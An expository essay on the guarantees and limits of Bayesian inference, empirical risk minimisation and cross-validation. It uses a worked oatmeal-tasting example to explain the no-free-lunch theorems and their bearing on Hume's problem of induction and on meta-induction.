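# The limits of Bayesian inference, empirical risk minimisation and cross-validation

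## What the three methods do and what they need as input

Bayesian inference, empirical risk minimisation and cross-validation are three general methods for learning from data. Statisticians and engineers use them to forecast the next observation and to sort new cases into categories. Bayesian inference starts with weights on a set of hypotheses and revises the weights by the rules of probability as data arrive. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the hypothesis that makes the fewest errors on the available data. Cross-validation sets part of the data aside, trains several methods on the rest, and keeps the one that predicts the held-out part best.

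Besides data, Bayesian inference needs a prior, ERM needs a hypothesis class, and cross-validation needs a list of candidate methods, all of which the user must supply. Mathematicians have proved useful guarantees for all three, each comparing the method with the best of what the user supplied. A method can therefore satisfy its guarantee and still predict badly if nothing the user supplied predicts well.

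### A small classification problem

Suppose someone eats a bowl of oatmeal every morning and wants to predict whether it will be tasty. Before tasting it, they can check whether it is hot or cold, whether its colour is bright or dull, and whether it reeks. This example comes from *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021). There are 2³ = 8 kinds of bowl. A prediction rule, or classifier, labels each kind "tasty" or "not tasty", so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

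A hypothesis class is the set of rules a method may choose from. One class for this problem contains all 256 rules. A much smaller one contains only the eight rules that use at most one feature. These are "tasty if hot", "tasty if cold", the corresponding pairs for colour and smell, and the constant rules "always tasty" and "never tasty".

To grade a rule, we need an assumption about where the bowls come from. The usual assumption is that each morning's bowl is an independent draw from the same unknown probability distribution over a bowl's features and taste. Such data are called independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. The risk of a rule is its expected loss on a new draw. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the risk is the probability of an error.

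In an invented example, half the bowls are hot, and one in five reeks, whatever its temperature. A bowl is tasty with probability 0.9 if it is hot and does not reek, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Colour makes no difference. The rule "tasty if hot" has a risk of 0.18, the lowest among the eight one-feature rules. The rule "tasty if hot and not reeking" has a risk of 0.10, and none of the 256 rules has a lower risk.

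The eater knows none of this and has only the training data, a record of n bowls already tasted. The eater can compute a rule's empirical risk, which is its average loss on that record. If "tasty if hot" was wrong about 4 of the first 20 bowls, its empirical risk is 0.20.

The i.i.d. assumption gives each rule a single, stable risk. Through the law of large numbers, it also makes the empirical risk of any one fixed rule approach that risk as the record grows. Researchers disagree about how often real data satisfy the assumption. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, cites Grünwald for the view that it can be quite realistic in some situations and Glenn Shafer for a more sceptical view. If the kitchen changes its supplier in March, for example, February's bowls are evidence about a distribution that no longer applies. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald,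 the guarantees for ERM extend to stationary data, where successive cases may depend on each other but the probabilities do not change over time, and not much further.

### Bayesian inference: data and a prior

Bayesian inference takes data and a prior as input. Its hypotheses are probability distributions, and those with positive prior weight make up the model. The eight one-feature rules can be turned into such hypotheses by having each give probability 0.9 to the label it predicts and 0.1 to the other. Suppose each has a prior weight of 1/8, and the first bowl is hot, bright and reeking, and turns out to be tasty. Four of the rules predicted that ("tasty if hot", "tasty if bright", "tasty if reeking" and "always tasty"). Bayes's rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the outcome, then rescales the results to sum to one. The four successful rules rise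 from 0.125 to 0.225 each, and the other four fall to 0.025 each. These new weights are the posterior. The probability that another bowl with the same features is tasty is the weighted average of the eight forecasts, which rises from 0.5 to 0.82. Choosing the label with the larger probability gives a plain classifier. Without a prior, there would be no weights to multiply, and the output would be undefined.

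The guarantee concerns log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the event occurs and a forecast of 0.1 costs 2.30. Over a run of forecasts the losses add up to minus the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, and that product is the probability which the forecaster gave to the whole sequence. For the Bayesian forecaster this is a weighted average over the hypotheses, with the prior weights w(h):

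P_Bayes(data) = Σ w(h) · P_h(data) ≥ w(h) · P_h(data), for every h in the model.

The inequality holds because a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them. Taking minus the logarithm of both ends gives

log-loss of Bayes ≤ log-loss of h + ln(1/w(h)).

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, proves the bound in this way for every finite sequence of outcomes. *Precise Regret Bounds for Log-loss via a Truncated Bayesian Algorithm* (2022) covers the setting of the oatmeal example, where the forecaster sees the features of each case before predicting its label. There too, the features and labels can be anything.

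Suppose that "tasty if hot" is wrong on 36 of 200 mornings. Its cumulative log-loss is about 100.2, and the Bayesian forecaster's is at most ln 8, or about 2.1, higher, which makes it at most 102.3. With 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, the extra log-loss would be at most 6.9, however long the run. That is at most 0.035 per forecast over 200 forecasts and 0.0007 over 10,000.

The proof assumes nothing about the origin of the data, so the bound holds without the i.i.d. assumption, even if someone chooses the labels to make the forecaster do badly. But it limits only the total loss of a series of forecasts. It does not show that the posterior concentrates on the true hypothesis, or that the model contains a true one. In a model with a continuous parameter, any single value usually has a prior weight of zero. The bound in this form then places no limit on the loss, and one has to compare the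 forecaster with a small neighbourhood of values instead.

The extra loss depends on the prior, so it matters what a prior represents. On the subjective reading, which goes back to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, it represents the user's beliefs. One could elicit these by asking at what odds the eater would bet on each hypothesis. The subjective reading requires that a person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and that the person revise them by Bayes's rule, but it places no further constraint on the starting beliefs. An eater who is already half convinced that temperature determines tastiness gives "tasty if hot" a prior of 0.5, and the extra loss relative to that rule falls to ln 2, or 0.7. For an eater who gives it one chance in a thousand, the extra loss can be as high as 6.9.

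Bayesian inference is optimal for someone who holds the beliefs in the prior, in the sense that no other procedure has a lower expected risk as that person calculates it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that it is futile to tell such a person that some rival procedure is equally justified. Some subjectivists go further and hold that performance is irrelevant, because any other way of combining a prior with data would be incoherent. The optimality claim is weak because a person with foolish beliefs can make it with equal justification.

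Most practitioners choose their priors pragmatically. They assume that the model contains the distribution that generated the data, but they choose the prior for reasons other than belief, such as ease of computation or good behaviour in the worst case. Flat or "noninformative" priors are often chosen for their worst-case behaviour. In logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, a common prior for each weight is a bell curve centred at zero, and few of the people who use it would bet at the odds it implies. They therefore can't justify the method as optimal given their own beliefs. They can rely instead on theorems which state that, for a suitable prior and under weak conditions on the model, the posterior concentrates around the true distribution at a known rate, whichever member of the model that is. These theorems support the method only to the extent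 that there is reason to think the model is correct.

### Empirical risk minimisation: data and a hypothesis class

ERM takes training data and a hypothesis class as input. It counts the errors that each rule in the class makes on the data and outputs a rule with the fewest, breaking ties arbitrarily. Its theory grew out of work that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published in 1971. The user states no probabilities and, in choosing the class, assumes only that some rule in it has a risk low enough to be useful. This assumption is weaker than the one behind a pragmatic prior, because no rule in the class has to be true.

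Sterkenburg and Grünwald give the guarantee in the following form. Let F be a class of |F| rules and let the training data be n i.i.d. cases. Then the expected risk of the rule that ERM picks exceeds the risk of the best rule in F by at most

√( ln|F| / (2n) ),

whatever the distribution behind the data.

For a rule fixed in advance, the errors on the training data behave like tosses of a biased coin, and the empirical risk is an unbiased estimate of the risk. ERM instead picks the rule with the fewest errors on that data, so the proof has to account for the fact that the lowest of many noisy counts tends to be low partly by luck.

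The first step is to measure the luck of a single fixed rule. Call the amount by which its risk exceeds its empirical risk its gap. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent quantities, shows that the expected value of exp(ηn · gap) is at most exp(η²n/8) for any positive number η. Now consider the rule that ERM picks, whichever it turns out to be. Its exponential is one of the |F| exponentials, so it cannot exceed their sum, and the expected value of the sum is at most |F| · exp(η²n/8). Taking logarithms (by Jensen's inequality the expected gap is no larger than the logarithm of the expected exponential, divided by ηn) gives

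expected gap ≤ ln|F| / (ηn) + η/8.

The right-hand side is smallest at η = √(8 ln|F| / n), where it equals √(ln|F|/(2n)). So on average the risk of ERM's rule exceeds its empirical risk by no more than that. ERM picks the rule with the lowest empirical risk, so the empirical risk of its rule is no higher than that of the best rule in F. The best rule was fixed before the data arrived, so on average its empirical risk equals its risk. Together these facts give the bound, which is that on average the risk of ERM's rule exceeds that of the best rule by at most √(ln|F|/(2n)). The same steps in reverse show that a method that picks the rule with the most errors on the data has, on average, a risk within the same margin of the worst rule's.

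The number of rules enters only through its logarithm, so large classes are affordable. The bound comes to the following values:

| Rules in the class | n = 50 | n = 200 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.144 | 0.072 | 0.010 |
| 256 | 0.235 | 0.118 | 0.017 |
| 1,000 | 0.263 | 0.131 | 0.019 |

With 1,000 rules and 200 cases, the expected risk is within about 0.13 of the best in the class, and with 10,000 cases it is within 0.019.

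*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024) splits the risk of the chosen rule into the approximation error, which is the risk of the best rule in the class, and the estimation error, which is the rest. The guarantee behind these figures limits only the estimation error. In the oatmeal example, the approximation error is 0.18 for the one-feature rules and 0.10 for all 256 rules. After 50 bowls, the guaranteed ceiling on expected risk is 0.18 + 0.144, about 0.32, for the small class and 0.10 + 0.235, about 0.34, for the large one. After 200 bowls, it is 0.25 for the small class and 0.22 for the large one. The large class therefore has the better guarantee once there is enough data, but the eater cannot calculate how much is enough without knowing the two approximation errors.

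The training data do give a hint, however. By a related bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, the empirical risks of all the rules in a finite class F are simultaneously within √( ln(2|F|/δ) / (2n) ) of their risks. For 1,000 rules, 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, this is 0.023. If even the best rule in the class is wrong about 40 per cent of the training data, the user has good reason to suspect that the class contains no good rule. Sterkenburg cautions that the guarantee only gives the probability, before anyone draws the sample, that the sample will be representative. Inferring the probability that a particular rule is good needs a further argument.

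The bounds can also be pessimistic, because they cover every possible distribution, including many that a user would immediately rule out. Similar bounds exist for infinite classes, where ln|F| has no finite value. One substitute for ln|F| is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of cases that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. The one-feature rules have VC dimension 3. Given a bowl that is only hot, one that is only bright and one that only reeks, the eight rules produce all eight possible labellings. The class of all 256 rules has VC dimension 8. For an infinite class, a guarantee of this kind for all distributions is possible exactly when the VC dimension is finite.

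### Cross-validation: data and a list of candidate methods

Cross-validation takes data and a list of learning methods as input. The simplest version to analyse, two-fold forward validation, trains each of the m methods on the first half of the data and outputs whichever of the m resulting rules makes the fewest errors on the second half. Full two-fold cross-validation repeats this with the halves swapped. The more common M-fold version divides the data into M parts and holds out each in turn. People often then retrain the winning method on all the data.

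The candidates can be of any kind. They may be ERM with m different hypothesis classes, such as decision trees of depth 1, 2, 3 and so on. The class of trees of every depth would be too large for ERM alone. The candidates may also be methods with no explicit hypothesis class, such as k-nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a new case by a majority vote among the k most similar training cases. With k = 1, such a classifier makes no errors on its training data, provided that no two cases have identical features, so k can be chosen by error on held-out data but not by training error.

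For forward validation, Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that on i.i.d. data the expected risk of the final rule exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

√( ln m / n ).

This follows from the bound for ERM. The m rules depend only on the first half of the data, so choosing the one with the fewest errors on the second half is ERM over a fixed class of m rules with n/2 cases. Putting m and n/2 into the earlier formula gives √((ln m)/n). With 1,000 cases, the bound is 0.055 for 20 candidates and rises only to 0.118 for a million. It does not become uninformative unless the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of cases. A similar bound, with a different constant, holds for M-fold cross-validation as long as M stays fixed while n grows. Leave-one-out validation, which holds out a single case at a time, is harder to analyse.

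"Best candidate" here means the best after training on half the data, which can raise the ceiling. Suppose the eater cannot decide between the two hypothesis classes and uses forward validation to choose between them after 200 bowls. ERM over all 256 rules has a ceiling of 0.27 after training on 100 bowls, and choosing between two candidates adds √(ln 2/200), or 0.06, for a total of about 0.33. If the eater had settled on the large class from the start, the ceiling would have been 0.22. Forward validation does give the undecided eater some protection against picking the wrong class.

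### Data-only and model-dependent algorithms

Sterkenburg and Grünwald distinguish data-only from model-dependent algorithms. A data-only algorithm is a fixed function from data to conclusions, with every other choice already built in. An example is nearest-neighbour classification with k = 5 and a fixed measure of similarity. A model-dependent algorithm needs both data and a model to yield a conclusion. ERM and Bayesian inference are model-dependent, and so is cross-validation if one counts its list of candidates as the model. Sterkenburg and Grünwald find the same idea in the philosopher Samir Okasha, who denies that there are general rules of induction but accepts Bayesian updating. His reason is that updating alone does not determine what someone should believe given the data, since the result also depends on what they believed before.

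It is not always obvious whether an algorithm is data-only or model-dependent. A support vector machine, a widely used type of classifier, looks data-only once the user has chosen its kernel, the function that measures how similar two cases are. But it can equally be described as a penalised form of ERM over a class of rules that the kernel determines. Conversely, any model-dependent algorithm becomes data-only once the user fills in the model. For example, when the user specifies the eight one-feature rules as the class, ERM becomes a particular function from records of oatmeal to predictions.

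That function has an inductive bias, the assumptions that lead it to prefer one extrapolation from the data to another, and the bias can be badly wrong. If the kitchen changes so that a bowl is tasty exactly when it is hot or bright but not both, with the four combinations of temperature and colour equally common and smell irrelevant, every one-feature rule has a risk of 0.5. ERM over those eight rules is still guaranteed to stay within 0.072 of the best of them after 200 bowls, but it predicts no better than a coin toss. The Bayesian forecaster with the eight hypotheses described earlier also keeps its guarantee, but each hypothesis now loses about 1.20 per bowl on average, compared with 0.69 for forecasting 0.5 every morning. Cross-validation does not help if all its candidates choose among one-feature rules. The problem is still easy for ERM over all 256 rules, which has an approximation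 error of zero here and an expected risk of at most 0.118 after the same 200 bowls.

A larger class solves the problem in this case but not in general. By the no-free-lunch theorems, every data-only algorithm fails to do well in some situation where another data-only algorithm does well.

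## The no-free-lunch theorems: why no rule works on data alone

Proving the simplest no-free-lunch theorem requires only counting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate it with a version of the breakfast example in which the eater ignores temperature, colour and smell. Each morning the eater guesses whether the oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), using only the record of earlier mornings. Three mornings have 2³ = 8 possible histories, from TTT to NNN. A forecasting rule gives a guess for every possible record: the empty record on the first morning, T or N on the second, and TT, TN, NT or NN on the third. With two possible guesses for each of these seven records, there are 2⁷ = 128 forecasting rules, all of them data-only algorithms.

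The table below sorts the eight histories by how many wrong guesses three of the rules would make. "Same as yesterday" and "opposite of yesterday" both start by guessing "tasty".

| Wrong guesses | "Always tasty" | "Same as yesterday" | "Opposite of yesterday" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | TTT | TTT | TNT |
| 1 | TTN, TNT, NTT | TTN, TNN, NNN | TTN, TNN, NTN |
| 2 | TNN, NTN, NNT | TNT, NTT, NNT | TTT, NTT, NNT |
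| 3 | NNN | NTN | NNN |

Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two in three, and three in one. The other 125 rules have the same spread. For any given rule, each history produces a sequence of hits and misses. Two different histories always produce different sequences, because on the first morning when they differ, the rule makes the same guess in both and is right in only one. Only eight sequences are possible, so each occurs in exactly one of the eight histories. If all the histories are equally probable, every rule is wrong half the time on average, the same as guessing by coin toss.

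A rule that states probabilities also has an average error of 1/2, if its error each morning is the probability it gave to the wrong outcome. A cautious rule has fewer very good and very bad histories, but the same average. Under other loss functions, rules can have different averages. Under log-loss, for example, a rule that forecasts 0.9 every morning does worse on average than one that forecasts 0.5.

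### The theorem for classification

Suppose now that the eater uses the three features again and they fully determine the taste. The eater has tried six of the eight kinds of bowl and disliked them all. There are four ways to label the two remaining kinds as liked or disliked. Whatever an algorithm predicts for them, it is right about both under one labelling, right about one under two labellings, and wrong about both under one. Its error on the untasted kinds, averaged over the four labellings, is 1/2.

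The general theorem comes from two papers, Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, and Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. It also covers cases where the taste is partly random. A learning situation is then a probability distribution over a bowl's features and taste. The theorem concerns the off-training-set risk, which is the probability of an error on a new bowl of a kind that does not occur in the training data. It averages this risk uniformly over learning situations: each kind of bowl x has its own probability p(x) of being tasty, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and independent of the others. For every data-only algorithm, every distribution of features, and every sample size that leaves some kinds unseen,

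average off-training-set risk = 1/2.

The proof resembles the count above. If a kind of bowl does not occur in the data, the data carry no information about its p(x), because the probabilities for different kinds are independent. The average value of p(x) is therefore still 1/2, and either label is wrong half the time on average. Averaging over all unseen kinds and all possible training sets doesn't change this. Schaffer described the result as a conservation law, by which good performance in some learning situations must be offset by equally bad performance in others.

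The choice of error measure is disputed because learning theory normally counts errors on all new cases, including those of a kind already seen in training. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, argues that this measure mixes the ability to recall training cases with the ability to generalise beyond them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that there can still be more to learn about familiar kinds. If hot, bright bowls are tasty 70 per cent of the time, tasting one isn't enough to determine what to predict for the next.

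With many features, the choice makes little difference. Sterkenburg and Grünwald use a 2006 result by Roos and colleagues to show that, for n training cases and m yes-or-no features whose combinations are all equally common, the two expected risks differ by at most n/2ᵐ. With 40 features and a million training cases, the difference is less than one in a million.

### Wolpert's reading: cross-validation and its opposite

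Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. In the 1996 paper he applied this to cross-validation and "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the candidate with the worst held-out score. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) describes two scientists who choose from the same list of favourite algorithms, one by cross-validation and the other by anti-cross-validation. Because the list is fixed, each scientist's procedure is a function from data to predictions, so the theorem applies to both.

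In the example of the six disliked bowls, suppose the candidates are "always tasty" and "never tasty". Cross-validation picks "never tasty", which made no held-out errors, and anti-cross-validation picks "always tasty", which was wrong every time. If the two untasted kinds are also bad, cross-validation's choice is right about both and anti-cross-validation's is wrong about both. If both are good, the reverse is true, and if only one is good, each choice is right about one. The same holds for ERM and "anti-ERM", which picks the rule with the most errors on the training data.

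Wolpert extends the argument to science. If the features describe how an experiment is set up and the label is its outcome, a learning situation is a set of physical laws. A scientist whose theories are more accurate than a rival's in one set of universes will have less accurate theories in the rest. Wolpert agrees that hardly any scientist would prefer anti-cross-validation, and that realistic targets on which it wins are difficult to construct. He infers that the preference for cross-validation must depend on an assumption about which learning situations are probable, one that nobody has formalised.

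### The objection to uniform averaging

Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accepted the mathematics but argued that it matters only in a uniformly random universe. Suppose the eater has tried 900 of 1,000 kinds of bowl and liked every one. Under the uniform average, each of the remaining 100 is still as likely to be bad as good. All algorithms do equally well under this average because it describes a world with nothing to learn.

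The uniform distribution implies definite beliefs, even though it can look like an expression of ignorance. Someone who considers all histories of 1,000 mornings equally probable must be more than 99.8 per cent sure that between 450 and 550 of them will be tasty. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has pointed out that, for infinite histories, the uniform distribution gives probability 1 to the set of sequences that no computer program could generate. He concludes that people who adopt it are strongly biased, because they are certain in advance that the world is irregular.

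A distribution can also be uniform in more than one way. One could give a probability of 1/4 to each possible number of tasty mornings (0, 1, 2 or 3) and divide it equally among the histories with that number, instead of giving each of the eight three-day histories a probability of 1/8. TTT and NNN then have a probability of 1/4 each, and the other six have 1/12 each. After two tasty mornings, the probability of a third is 3/4. The expected error of "same as yesterday" falls to 0.39, that of "opposite of yesterday" rises to 0.61, and that of "always tasty" stays at 0.50. Of the two distributions, only the original gives every rule the same expected error.

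Rao and colleagues proposed weighting each learning situation by the probability that it actually occurs. With this weighting, all algorithms perform equally well on average only if the world has certain symmetries, and they saw no reason to assume in advance that it does.

Wolpert's answer to this, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald report it, was that the burden of proof is on the user of an algorithm to show that the true distribution over learning situations favours it. He also argued that "as many" distributions favour one algorithm as favour another, so the uniform case is the average one, not an exception. He supported this with a further theorem about the average over all possible distributions, but that average is equivalent to the original one. In the oatmeal example with fully determined tastes, averaging uniformly over all distributions on the 256 labellings gives each labelling an average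 weight of 1/256, the same weight it has under the uniform distribution. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that moving to distributions over distributions does not settle the question, because one can still ask why the average at that level should be uniform.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also think that earlier critics conceded too much. Rao and colleagues conjectured that our world has strong regularities, and Christophe Giraud-Carrier and Foster Provost proposed in 2005 that machine learning rests on a general assumption that learning problems are not uniformly distributed. Wolpert could agree with both, since he had himself given this as the reason some algorithms do better in practice, and then ask for a formal justification of the assumption, which is hard to provide. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that because Wolpert claims the algorithms are equivalent, he must justify the distribution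 that claim assumes.

They also question whether probabilities of learning situations mean anything. If they are degrees of belief, somebody has to hold them, and philosophers and statisticians have long given up the idea that a uniform distribution is the only rational one for someone who knows nothing. If they are physical chances, we would need an account of a random process that generates learning situations, and Wolpert only sketches one.

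In his 2020 restatement, Wolpert denies that he ever advocated a uniform distribution and describes it as a mathematical tool. An algorithm's expected performance, he explains, is the sum of its performance on every possible target, weighted by the probability of each target. An algorithm does well if its performance across targets is aligned with those probabilities. Saying that the real distribution is non-uniform therefore does not justify a particular algorithm, because a non-uniform distribution may favour any algorithm. For example, the distribution that favoured "same as yesterday" has a mirror image that favours "opposite of yesterday" by just as much.

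Wolpert is right about this, and the point is enough to show that mathematics alone can't rank data-only algorithms. It doesn't follow that the algorithms are equivalent, because ranking them equal requires a uniform average, while merely lacking grounds to rank them does not.

Two algorithms with the same average performance can still differ in how often each beats the other. One might win by 0.01 in 99 situations and lose by 0.99 in one. Wolpert speculates that such "head-to-head" differences might eventually justify preferring cross-validation to anti-cross-validation. Anyone making that argument would still need to explain why many small wins should count for more than one large loss.

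### A version without averaging

Sterkenburg and Grünwald propose a weaker claim that does without a distribution over learning situations:

For every data-only algorithm, there is a learning situation in which it does not perform well and another data-only algorithm does.

The uniform average still helps to prove this, but only by showing that a labelling with high error exists. If an algorithm's off-training-set error averages 1/2 over the 256 labellings of the oatmeal example, its error must be at least 1/2 for some labelling. An algorithm that ignores the data and always outputs that labelling makes no errors when that labelling is correct. The proof does not depend on how probable the labelling is.

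A version in the 2014 textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David uses the ordinary risk, which includes the kinds of cases seen in training. If there are at most half as many training cases as possible kinds, then for every algorithm there is a learning situation in which its expected risk is at least 1/4, although another algorithm has a risk of zero.

If all eight kinds of bowl are equally common and the eater tastes four bowls, at least four kinds remain untasted, so at least half of all future bowls will be of an unfamiliar kind. Averaged over the 256 labellings, any algorithm is wrong about half of these unfamiliar bowls, so its average risk is at least 1/4. Under some labelling, its expected risk must therefore be at least 1/4. Because risk can't exceed 1, the algorithm's risk under that labelling is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

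With eight kinds of bowl, the problem disappears once the eater has tasted enough of them. With 40 yes-or-no features, there are about 1.1 trillion kinds, and the theorem applies to any training set of up to about 550 billion cases. The class of all possible rules is certain to contain the best one, but it has 2 to the power of 1.1 trillion members. Under the ERM bound from the previous section, a user who ran ERM over that class would need about six trillion cases to bring the excess risk below 1/4. Any class small enough to be useful with less data has to leave out most rules.

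Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the weaker claim holds in most of the standard frameworks. These include the prediction of infinite sequences by computable methods, for which Hilary Putnam and Gordon Belot proved versions of the claim. It does not hold for every conceivable learning problem, because someone could define a problem so narrowly that one algorithm handles every situation it allows.

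### How the theorem fits the guarantee for ERM

The Wolpert and Schaffer theorem seems to conflict with the guarantee for ERM. By the theorem, ERM and anti-ERM both have an average off-training-set risk of 1/2. But ERM is guaranteed to come close to the best rule in its class in every learning situation, and anti-ERM is guaranteed to come equally close to the worst. Wolpert's use of off-training-set risk doesn't remove the apparent conflict, because with many features it is almost equal to ordinary risk.

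Sterkenburg and Grünwald reconcile the theorem with ERM's guarantee by working out what the uniform average implies about the hypothesis class. If ERM has a risk close to that of the best rule in the class, anti-ERM has a risk close to that of the worst, and both average 1/2, then the best and worst rules must also have average risks close to 1/2. For example, suppose there are 40 binary features, with all combinations equally common, and any class of 1,000 rules. Each rule's risk is an average over 1.1 trillion kinds of case, each with its own random p(x), so the randomness almost entirely cancels out. Even the best of the 1,000 rules typically has a risk only about a millionth below 1/2. ERM does find a rule close to the best, as guaranteed, but that rule is hardly better than random guessing.

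The guarantee also limits how anti-ERM can win in any single learning situation, with no averaging over situations. Write ε for the ERM bound, √(ln|F|/(2n)). If anti-ERM does as well as ERM or better, then the two guarantees together give

worst risk − ε ≤ risk of anti-ERM ≤ risk of ERM ≤ best risk + ε,

and so the best and worst rules differ by at most 2ε. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 cases, this is less than 0.04. Anti-ERM can therefore win only when it hardly matters which rule one picks. The same reasoning applies to forward validation. With 20 candidates and 1,000 cases, choosing the candidate with the worst held-out score can be the better policy only if the candidates' expected risks all lie within about 0.11 of each other.

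This is a strong reason to prefer ERM to anti-ERM, and it requires no assumption about which situations are probable. Suppose a user thinks the class may contain a good rule. If it does, ERM will probably find a rule nearly as good, while anti-ERM will do about as badly as the class allows. If it doesn't, the user loses little by choosing ERM.

Wolpert argued in the 1996 paper that, despite such guarantees, a low training error, a small VC dimension and a large training set do not together justify concluding that the off-training-set error is probably small. His reason, given in 2020, is that the guarantees treat the true target as fixed and average over possible data sets, whereas a user has one known data set and an unknown target. On this view, the user needs the expected error given the actual data, which no one can calculate without a prior over targets. Wolpert notes that this is part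 of an old dispute between Bayesian and non-Bayesian statisticians.

The logical point is correct, but in this case the uniform prior is hard to maintain. Suppose that ERM over 1,000 rules finds one that is wrong on only 1 per cent of 10,000 cases, with 40 features and hardly any repeated kinds. Under the uniform prior the labels are fair coin tosses, and the probability that any of the 1,000 rules would fit them so well is below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. Someone completely certain of the uniform prior would have to treat the fit as a coincidence and go on expecting an error rate of 1/2. Anyone who had thought there was even a one-in-a-billion chance that the class contained such a good rule would now be practically certain that it does.

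### Hume's problem and the local view of induction

The dispute about the theorems resembles a much older one about induction. David Hume asked in the eighteenth century what reason we have to expect unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. We can't prove deductively that they will, because we can suppose without contradiction that nature will change. If we argue from the past uniformity of nature, we assume that the past is a guide to the future, which is what we set out to justify. Hume concluded that induction has no rational justification.

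In *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction* (2016), Schurz calls the theorem "a radicalized version of Hume's induction skepticism". Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it corresponds only to the deductive half of Hume's argument. The theorem shows that no one can prove mathematically that a given data-only algorithm will work, but there might still be good empirical grounds for using it.

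The theorem does count against attempts to justify induction by pure reasoning. The philosopher Roger White proposed in 2015 that induction is reliable because it succeeds on far more sequences of events than it fails on. *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) uses the theorem against this proposal. In the three-day example, "same as yesterday" and "opposite of yesterday" each make at most one mistake in four of the eight histories.

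The theorem leads to full scepticism only with Hume's further premise that all induction relies on a single assumption about the world. In an early paper, *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, Wolpert similarly argued that anyone who fits a function to training data and trusts the result is implicitly making an assumption about the physical universe. That assumption then needs to be justified, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so without using induction.

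Several philosophers reject the premise. Elliott Sober argues that Hume confused the claim that every inductive inference needs some assumption with the claim that there is one assumption they all need. The first may be true, but the second doesn't follow from it, just as the fact that everyone has a mother doesn't mean that one person is everyone's mother. The eater assumes that the kitchen won't change its recipe this month. An astronomer predicting an eclipse doesn't need that assumption but does need others.

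Okasha and John Norton add that there are no universal rules of induction for a sceptic to attack. Norton, unlike Okasha, rejects even Bayesian updating. Marc Lange questions this local picture of induction, using cases from the history of science to argue that researchers sometimes make successful inductions with very little background theory to supply local assumptions.

### Justification relative to a model

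Sterkenburg and Grünwald apply the local view to machine learning. They argue that it makes no sense to ask what the world must be like for ERM to work, because ERM does nothing until the user supplies a hypothesis class. Whether a particular class suits a particular problem is a local question, while whether ERM makes good use of the class it is given can be settled mathematically. ERM is therefore justified relative to a model: if there is reason to believe that the class contains a good rule, there is reason to believe that ERM will find one. Anti-ERM has no such justification. Sterkenburg and Grünwald know of no condition under which it would be the better method for the same class, and they doubt that anyone could formulate one.

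A reviewer of Sterkenburg and Grünwald's paper objected that ERM is biased whatever the class, since it assumes that the evidence so far is not misleading, whereas anti-ERM assumes that it is. They accept that this could be called a bias, but trace it to the assumption of i.i.d. data, which is part of the definition of the learning problem. Given i.i.d. data, one can prove that rules with few errors in a large sample tend to have few errors later. A user who doubts that the data are i.i.d. has reason to doubt ERM, but no more reason to trust anti-ERM.

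The user still has to justify the model. If the eater chose the one-feature rules because temperature alone predicted tastiness at another hotel, that choice was itself an inductive inference, and its assumptions also need support. Sober himself recognised that the local view replaces Hume's circle with an endless regress. Okasha finds the regress less troubling, because the sceptic can no longer claim that all inductive reasoning depends on one enormous and untestable assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think this settles the question, but they observe that the regress soon leads to assumptions that nobody reached by machine learning. They conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems leave Hume's problem unchanged.

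Sterkenburg later suggested that users need not follow the regress to its end. He draws on a pragmatist tradition, including Charles Sanders Peirce and Isaac Levi, in which inquiry always starts from beliefs that the inquirer does not currently doubt. The inquirer's task is to improve those beliefs when new data arrive, and guarantees relative to a model help with this. The account reasonably describes a careful user, but Sterkenburg acknowledges that it is too neat for much of current practice. Engineers who train neural networks often choose an architecture by trial and error, without stating the assumptions it embodies.

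The pragmatist answer also does not explain why inference works so well in practice when prior knowledge is so limited. Wolpert called this a profound paradox, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree that their account does not resolve it.

### Meta-induction

Schurz has tried to answer Hume without relying on a model of the world. His proposal, meta-induction, is a forecasting method that tracks the performance of a list of other prediction methods and gives more weight to those that have done well so far. In *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, a response to a challenge from Sterkenburg, Schurz (2024) describes the argument in two steps. The first is a mathematical proof that meta-induction is an optimal way of making predictions. The second is the empirical claim that ordinary inductive methods have the better track record up to now, so meta-induction favours them.

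The proof belongs to the same branch of mathematics as the Bayesian log-loss bound. It compares a forecaster with the methods on its list, and it holds for any sequence of outcomes. The result is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems for the same reason that the guarantee for ERM is. Averaged uniformly over all histories, every method on the list does about as well as guessing in the long run, so a forecaster can do about as well as the best of them and still be no better than guessing.

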